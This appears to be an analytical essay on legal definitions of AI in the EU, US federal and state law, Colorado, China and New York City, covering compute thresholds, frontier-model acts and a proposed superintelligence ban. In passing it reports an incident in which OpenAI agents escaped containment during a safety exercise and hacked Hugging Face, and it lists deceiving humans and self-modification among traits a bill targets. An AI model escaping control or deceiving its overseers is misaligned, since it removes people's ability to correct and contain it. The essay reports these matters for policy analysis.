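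Walker calls this an error. A reasonable defence is that the memorandum carries out the listing requirement of the 2022 Act, which uses the older definition. Executive Order 14434, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, did not change the legal definition. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed leaving the five-part definition unchanged and adding a separate definition of artificial general intelligence elsewhere in section 238.

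Having two definitions causes less confusion than it might, because OMB tells agencies how to read the old one. It tells them to exclude systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which removes most of the rule-based programs that worried Dalton. It also tells them not to treat any system as too simple to count, however few parameters it has, so a regression with six weights is AI to an American agency. The European Commission's guidelines do nearly the opposite, excluding some prediction systems for being basic.

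### What the federal definitions require

Neither definition by itself imposes duties on private companies. The memorandum's duties fall on federal agencies, and the heavier ones apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to credit and housing. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had a year from April 2025 to document these steps, and then had to switch off any AI function that did not comply, unless they had granted a waiver. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt.

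OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) repeats the wider duty to list AI uses every year. The Defense Department, for which Congress wrote the definition, doesn't have to list its individual uses.

The memorandum also helps with the licence plate readers that some city employees did not count as AI. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if law enforcement uses it for "tracking of non-governmental vehicles over time in public spaces". An official who reads that line is much less likely to leave plate readers out, even if they would not normally think of them as AI. The presumption applies only to systems that are AI, but naming the use removes most of the doubt about whether plate readers qualify.

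### Human-like and functional wording

Section 238(g) defines AI partly by comparing machines with people, while section 9401(3) defines it by what machines do. Krafft and colleagues found the same split between policy documents, which mostly compared AI with humans, and AI researchers, who mostly did not. Writers on AI policy may take this result as evidence about law, so the study's method deserves a closer look.

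Krafft and colleagues sorted definitions with a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. A definition can be about thinking or behaviour, and can judge either by a human or an ideal standard. "Making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" is about human behaviour. A definition based on achieving specific goals is about ideal behaviour, because a machine can reach a goal in a way no person would.

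Researchers were recruited in 2019 through international AI mailing lists and lists at several universities. In the first survey, 98 of them rated whether six technologies relied on AI, without being given a definition of AI.

| Technology | Researchers who at least somewhat agreed it was AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
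| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

People can evidently agree on most cases without agreeing on a definition. Only 18 of the researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of those used an ideal standard. Because that sample is small, the main evidence is the second survey, in which researchers chose among four examples, one of each type, and 65% chose an ideal definition. Krafft and colleagues also repeated both surveys with people they recruited through social media and their own contacts.

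The policy definitions came from an inventory of 83 documents kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch, narrowed to the 40 that were in English and had "artificial intelligence" in the title. Three people coded the definitions independently, and at least two of them agreed in all but two cases. A cruder check, a search for the word "human", found it in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

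That last check is weaker than it looks, because the search would count the OECD's 2019 definition as a comparison with humans since it contains the phrase "human-defined objectives". Yet Krafft and colleagues recommend that definition because it covers technologies already in use and emphasises that the goals are human goals.

A bigger problem is that the 40 documents include guidelines from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, and most are not texts that a court would apply. The study is good evidence of how organisations talked about AI policy between 2017 and 2019, but much weaker evidence about statutes. Congress adopted the OECD's functional wording soon afterwards, and most general definitions enacted since follow the same pattern.

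The study also can't show that definitions comparing AI with humans make people worry about different harms. In the first survey, 42% of researchers agreed that existential threats were relevant to AI research, compared with 82% for economic inequality and 83% for oppression and discrimination. Krafft and colleagues associated existential threats with human-like AI and the other two harms with ordinary AI. But 18 written definitions were far too few to tell whether researchers who compared AI with humans also worried more about existential threats.

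### State laws copy the OECD, and Colorado changes course

In 2024, California adopted a single definition of "artificial intelligence" and inserted it into several of its legal codes. It defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. The wording is the OECD's 2023 definition with small changes. The definition creates duties only through the statutes that use it.

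Texas used nearly the same words in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. Much software counts as AI under the Act, but private companies mostly face bans on deliberate misconduct, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Combining a broad definition with narrow duties makes sense if lawmakers mainly worry that wrongdoers might escape on a technicality.

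State legislators copied the sentence containing "infers", however, but did not copy the EU recital that excludes rules written by people. A Texas court would therefore have to decide for itself whether a hand-written eligibility program infers anything. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who reviewed the OECD text for Aspen Digital, also objects to the verb because people outside machine learning use it for reasoning and judgement, so the definition invites the thought that "If something can infer, then surely it can think". This label effect is plausible for officials who read the statute closely, but few members of the public will read it.

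Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a third version of the OECD definition and imposed much heavier duties, including risk management and impact assessments for "high-risk" systems. It never took effect in that form. Governor Jared Polis signed it while objecting to its "complex compliance regime", industry lobbied against it, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts. The complaints described in that article were about the burden on companies, so the definition was probably not why the first law was replaced.

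The replacement no longer depends on whether a system is AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. If the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits, the organisation must tell people beforehand. If such a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

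Garcia and Tursman trace this type of definition to the proposed federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. The definition needed no update when ChatGPT appeared because it did not depend on the technology. Garcia argues that lawmakers should sometimes leave AI undefined, since discrimination and unsafe products are older than AI and a law can address them directly. This argument fits Schuett's advice to start from the risk. But lawmakers then have to know the risk in advance, and a law about decisions on individuals will not cover dangers that don't involve such decisions.

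The Colorado definition still needs a long list of exceptions. It excludes calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and ten other technologies by name. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models. Machine learning appears nowhere else in the definition, so a hand-written program that decides claims appears to be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the exclusions as removing a broad range of software without machine learning, but the text doesn't support the conclusion that only learned systems remain.

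Another exception covers chatbots that answer questions or generate content. It applies if nobody markets or configures the chatbot for use in consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The definition could therefore cover one of two identical chatbots but not the other because their terms of service differ.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state attorney general may not be able to enforce it then. A federal court order of April 2026 bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Lawyers disagree about the deadline for that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from the new law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) counts from the end of the attorney general's rulemaking, which is due by January 2027. Chambers seems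 to be right, because the order, which Proskauer (2026) quotes, refers to 28 days "after final adoption of rulemaking".

### China defines services

China's national AI rules mostly define their scope by the services companies offer to users. The first major set, in force since March 2022, covers *algorithmic recommendation*. It applies to internet services that provide information to users by using algorithms to generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results, or make dispatch and allocation decisions. Examples include short-video feeds and apps that assign orders to delivery riders. Users must be able to turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics.

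Rules on *deep synthesis* followed in January 2023. The term refers to technology that uses generative algorithms to make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. It covers face-swapping and software that answers questions in dialogue, such as chatbots. Providers must label synthetic content that could confuse or mislead the public.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, define generative AI technology broadly, as models and related technology that can generate content. But they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

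The latest group is *human-like interactive services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for them in December 2025, covering AI products that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles and interact emotionally with people. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The comparison with humans is useful in this definition because the harm that the draft addresses, emotional dependence, arises from the products seeming human. Companion chatbots already exist, so the comparison does not direct attention to the hypothetical machines that Krafft and colleagues worried about.

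When the law defines services, a company knows whether it runs a video feed or a chatbot, and regulators can write duties to suit each. But new kinds of product need new rules, and one product can fall under several sets of rules at once. The rules also reflect the Chinese government's concern about influence on society. Providers must register their algorithms with the authorities if a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a test that has little to do with how capable the model is.

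Chinese scholars have proposed more general laws. A model law from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, first published in 2023, clearly draws on the OECD's definition. It describes AI as an automated system that has some autonomy, serves certain goals and can influence physical or virtual environments through predictions, recommendations or decisions. Another group of scholars published a draft in 2024 that defines AI as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour, for purposes such as prediction and content generation. This definition combines a comparison with human behaviour and the OECD's list of outputs. Neither draft has legal force.

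For exports, the Chinese government has turned to a list of technologies. On 16 October 2026, it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but exempts foreign users' access to it through a website, app or programming interface. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Like the EU's abandoned annex of techniques, such a list is precise when published but needs updating to stay current.

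### Four systems under four legal orders

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that rejects any claimant whose income is above a fixed limit, and officials wrote all its rules. A lender scores applicants with a logistic regression trained on past loans. A company offers a general chatbot to the public. An AI developer has an agent, available only to its own staff, that designs and runs experiments.

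The table shows separately whether each system meets the definition and whether duties follow. "US federal" means the two federal definitions and the memorandum on agency use. "Colorado" means the law that takes effect in 2027.

| System | Legal order | Meets the definition? | Do duties follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written benefits rule | EU | Probably not, since people defined all the rules | None under the AI Act |
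| | US federal | No, as OMB reads section 238(g); probably not under 9401(3) | None from AI rules |
| | Colorado | Yes | Yes, if the operator counts as "doing business in Colorado" |
| | China | No | None from the service rules; privacy law may apply |
| Logistic-regression credit scorer | EU | Probably, though a lender could dispute it | Yes, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| | US federal | Yes | Only if a federal agency uses it, for example to award loans |
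| | Colorado | Yes | Yes, including notice and an explanation of refusals |
| | China | No, if it only informs the lender's decision | None from the service rules; privacy law applies |
| Public chatbot | EU | Yes | Yes, including telling users that it is AI |
| | US federal | Yes | Only for agencies that use it |
| | Colorado | No, if it meets both conditions of the chatbot exception | None |
| | China | Yes, under more than one set of rules | Yes, including content rules and labelling |
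| Internal research agent | EU | Yes | Few or none, because of research exemptions |
| | US federal | Yes | None for a private developer |
| | Colorado | No, if it makes no decisions about individuals | None |
| | China | The technology does, but it is not a public service | None under the generative AI rules |

The definition determines the outcome mainly for the benefits rule. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, so extensive duties would apply to the program if it counted as AI. Because it doesn't, the AI Act does not protect claimants if a badly written rule wrongly rejects them. Colorado's law is the only one of the four that clearly covers the program itself. Its duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is uncertain whether that includes a government office. It probably does include a private contractor running the program for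 the office.

Colorado also requires a notice from any lender whose program scores applicants and influences the outcome, whether the program uses an older or a newer technique. This may change little in practice, because federal credit law already requires lenders to notify people they turn down, and a lender whose federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements doesn't need to send a second one.

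None of China's AI service rules fits the credit scorer well, but the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers programs that automatically assess a person's credit and make decisions. People can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse one made solely by automated means. Comparing only AI rules would miss these protections for Chinese borrowers.

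Unlike the benefits rule, the research agent easily meets the EU and US definitions and the Chinese definition of generative AI technology, but it carries almost no duties under any of them. The EU exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release. If the developer also used the agent for ordinary business, it might count as "put into service" for the developer's own use. The research exemption would then be harder to claim, but the heavier duties would still apply only if the use was high-risk.

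Most of the definitions already cover the agent, so a broader definition of AI would not change these results. The duties don't apply to it because they depend on decisions about individuals, contact with the public or use by a government agency. An agent that helps to build a more powerful model, or gets out of its developer's control, could do great harm without meeting any of those conditions. State frontier-model laws come closer to covering such an agent because they define the most capable models separately and place duties on their developers.

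## Legal terms for the most powerful systems

A spam filter and an agent that designs AI experiments are both "AI systems" under Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, and neither American definition separates them. These definitions describe a kind of machine, and their few mentions of degree, such as "varying levels of autonomy", exclude almost nothing. Lawmakers who worry about the most powerful systems therefore need another term and a way to decide which systems it covers.

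Legal definitions of the most powerful AI systems have mostly been based on the number of operations used in training, what a system can do, or the size of the developer. In practice, they combine these criteria because each gives odd results by itself.

### Thresholds in the EU, California and New York

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. A *general-purpose AI model* "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. There is no direct measure of significant generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* promises "straightforward technical criteria", mainly the amount of computation used in training. PPC Land's *EU clarifies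 AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model indicatively counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation.

One billion parameters is small, so the term covers far more than the most powerful models. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The threshold is also only a guide, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is excluded because it isn't general.

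Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act adds heavier duties for models with *systemic risk*, those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must address risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

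A provider whose model exceeds the EU's training-compute threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model is exceptional. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because very many businesses use it. The EU's test is therefore about capability, and training compute determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case first.

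California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has no such escape. It has applied since January 2026 and defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

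The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 relied on training compute and the cost of that compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to match California's act much more closely, including its revenue test. The act takes effect in January 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

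| Term | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | Generality, with 10²³ FLOP as a guide | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content |
| EU: general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | The above, plus measures against serious risks |
| California: frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report, incident reports |
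| California: large frontier developer | A frontier model and revenue above $500 million | The above, plus a published safety framework |
| New York, from 2027 | Close to California's | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

The California act covers the research agent that was exempt from nearly every other duty when only a lab's own staff used it. It requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The EU's definition, by contrast, excludes models used for research and development until they go on the market.

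### The arithmetic

Anyone who knows two facts about an ordinary language model can estimate its training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

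Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Parameters (15 trillion tokens) | Training compute | EU general-purpose guide (10²³) | EU systemic-risk presumption (10²⁵) | California (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
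| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above | Above |

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is close to the middle row. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The EU presumes that a model trained with this much compute carries systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model. Nobody has shown that danger begins at either threshold. The thresholds mostly reflect when lawmakers set them and how many companies they wanted to cover.

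For *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's presumption threshold, although it competed with the best public models of its day.

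### What the count misses

Training compute has advantages as a legal test besides being known in advance. An inspector can check it against records of the chips used, with little room for dispute. It also tracks capability fairly well among models built by similar methods in the same period. But as methods improve, the same ability takes fewer operations each year, as DeepSeek-V3 shows, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through models it was meant to cover. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, so it can become under-inclusive and over-inclusive at the same time.

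*Distillation* makes the first problem worse. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", which passes on part of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the student 10²⁴. The student may be nearly as good at writing malicious code, but its own training computation is below both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. The AI Act's recitals reduce this problem a little by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but they don't count the computation used to train the teacher. The New York legislature's June 2025 bill addressed distillation more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. California's act has no such clause.

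The training total also excludes the compute a model uses to answer. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it replies, and a company can run hundreds of copies together. Both can greatly improve the result without increasing the training total. A legal test based on the finished model will therefore treat a chatbot that answers immediately and an agent that works for a week as equally powerful if they run on the same model.

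Compute thresholds could be defended as only a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. That seems right for the EU, where the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The defence is weaker for California's act, which has no further step after the filter.

### Models that someone trains further

Developers keep training models after release, and other companies adapt them, so each law needs a rule for when later training matters. In the EU, further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This criterion is also indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality,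 capabilities or systemic risk.

According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider can therefore depend on what the original developer published. Suppose a startup spends 10²³ FLOP adapting the 70-billion-parameter model above. If the original developer published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the startup can calculate that the threshold is a third of 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well above what it spent. If the developer published nothing and the startup cannot estimate the original training compute, the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same work makes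 the startup a provider, even though the modified model would be identical.

A new provider has to document only the extra data and compute. But a company that passes the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

When California decides whether a model is a frontier model, it counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. But a developer is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. This sensibly protects a small firm that fine-tunes another company's giant model, but it also seems to leave a gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 10²⁵, the resulting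 model exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer.

### Company size

Lawmakers use a developer's revenue as a criterion because compliance costs money and they don't want to overload universities or startups with paperwork, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. The first version of the federal FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, also set requirements that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended this by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

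Investors can pay for a frontier model long before customers do. Safe Superintelligence, a startup whose only stated aim is to build superintelligence, was worth $32 billion in 2025 and had no product to sell. A company like that could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations and still face only California's lighter duties. A company's size is a poor basis for deciding how closely to watch it, though it works reasonably well for deciding how much paperwork the company can bear.

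### The superintelligence ban

Lawmakers care about capability, so an alternative is to write it into the definition. The most ambitious attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law and is unlikely to pass Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes a parallel effort in the United Kingdom.

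*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms human cognition in "most domains or tasks", or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. It defines "advanced" systems as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold Llama 3.1 passed in 2024, and would pause work on them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules.

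The wording had changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers call a machine that equals people across a broad range of tasks AGI, so the sponsors were proposing to ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary and wanted an AI agency, but thought a permanent ban went too far.

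"Exceeds in most domains" is narrower, but still much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which requires a wide lead over the best humans. A good public chatbot of late 2026 arguably already exceeds an average adult on most written tasks, though not the best specialist in each field. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control", but this half of the definition doesn't mention control, so an obedient system that outperformed people would also be illegal.

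The hardest part of the bill to defend is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

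Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues against the bill's list of traits mostly by quoting the sponsors. Their press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. If that description is true, today's leading models would be illegal under the bill. Whether AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. But, as Reason points out, the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

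This reading of the text seems correct, but whether it counts against the bill depends on the bill's purpose. Sanders and Casar want to stop frontier development now, and a definition that covers existing frontier models serves that aim. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

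Among the sponsors, Casar has come closest to giving an answer. While praising the prospect of medical breakthroughs, he said the bill would not pause all AI systems. That answers the concern about the pause, which has a compute threshold, but not the concern about the precursor traits, which have none in the wording that Reason describes. A small model that can deceive people in a bluffing game arguably has a listed trait, so the word "possess" could cover a hobbyist who downloads it.

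In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. Asked how that ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it. Schuett's attempt at a definition also covered a chess program that plays against itself, which suggests that the term won't be easy to define.

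An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, used a compute threshold to decide which systems the government would test and a capability definition to describe what the testers should look for. According to CongressDocket, the bill covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of superintelligence included capabilities such as long-term autonomous operation. Under the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, the government's testing programme would assess whether systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would develop options as drastic as nationalisation. A vague capability term is much less dangerous in that role, because misreading it does not carry a prison sentence.

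### Three proposals in Congress

Three other federal proposals had been made by December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in when a model comes under scrutiny, which matters at least as much as the number of operations.

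Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, so release is the main trigger. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations to check models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Some of the FRONTIER Act's vocabulary probably comes from the states. A June 2026 House discussion draft already defined "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, and California's act uses both terms.

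The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. Even a research agent that customers never use would need testing before staff could use it. The draft would also let the regulator limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to developing frontier models, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

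| Proposal | When a model comes under scrutiny | Who tests it | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluation of advanced models | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent organisations | Refusing a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators | Limiting the growth of capabilities |

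SAFE and the Sanders bill both target AI that builds better AI. Sanders and Casar wrote this trait into a criminal prohibition, so a court would have to decide what "automate" means. SAFE would instead let a regulator set the limits and adjust them as the technology changes. That flexibility makes the rules somewhat less certain, and most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. To limit growth, the regulator would also need a way to measure it.

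### Measuring AGI and "smarter than people"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which specifies the human to compare with. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities that psychologists built from test results, to divide general intelligence into ten parts, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with both scoring zero for storing long-term memories.

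This definition is far more precise than "most domains or tasks", and it shows where a system is weak, but it would make a poor legal trigger. A system that was perfect in nine of the ten areas but had no long-term memory would score 90% and not count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would be badly impaired, and for many jobs it would be. But if it had expert knowledge of viruses, it could be dangerous within a single conversation. Equal weights suit a definition of human-like intelligence, but a law about catastrophic risk has no reason to give hearing as much weight as reasoning. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't distinguish a system slightly above that level from one far beyond it.

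That upper range is what Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted to limit when they called for standards to keep people in control in November 2026. They proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

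perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20.

Perplexity has some advantages over training compute. It measures the finished model, so a developer couldn't stay under a limit by finding a more efficient training method or distilling a larger model. But it is an awkward measure of "smarter than people". In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people predict the next token, and even small models of the time beat them. Those models were not smarter than people in any sense a legislator would care about. Anyone setting a limit would have to judge which perplexity corresponds to which real abilities.

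Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offers to collaborate. Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a perplexity limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it a much better programmer without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. So a company close to its limit could keep improving its model that way with little change in its perplexity.

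## What happened when definitions were applied

Few AI laws have been in force long enough to leave records of how companies respond to their definitions. The best-documented is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software and took effect in July 2023. Students, civil liberties researchers and state auditors have since searched for the documents it requires.

### Hiring software in New York

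New York City's Local Law 144 covers *automated employment decision tools*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the definition, which begins very broadly with "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" or artificial intelligence. But the process must also produce a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must check the tool's results every year for differences between sexes and racial groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

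Most software that scores candidates fits the technical part of this definition, so coverage usually depends on the phrase "substantially assist or replace". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the phrase as any of three practices: relying solely on the tool's output, giving that output more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

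If an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 35% and references 25%, the law covers the scoring tool. If a competitor uses the same software but gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, the law doesn't cover it, even though the score can still rule out many candidates. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test and doesn't have to disclose its decision. The law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. The definition is loose partly because industry lobbying shaped it, according to research reviewed in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

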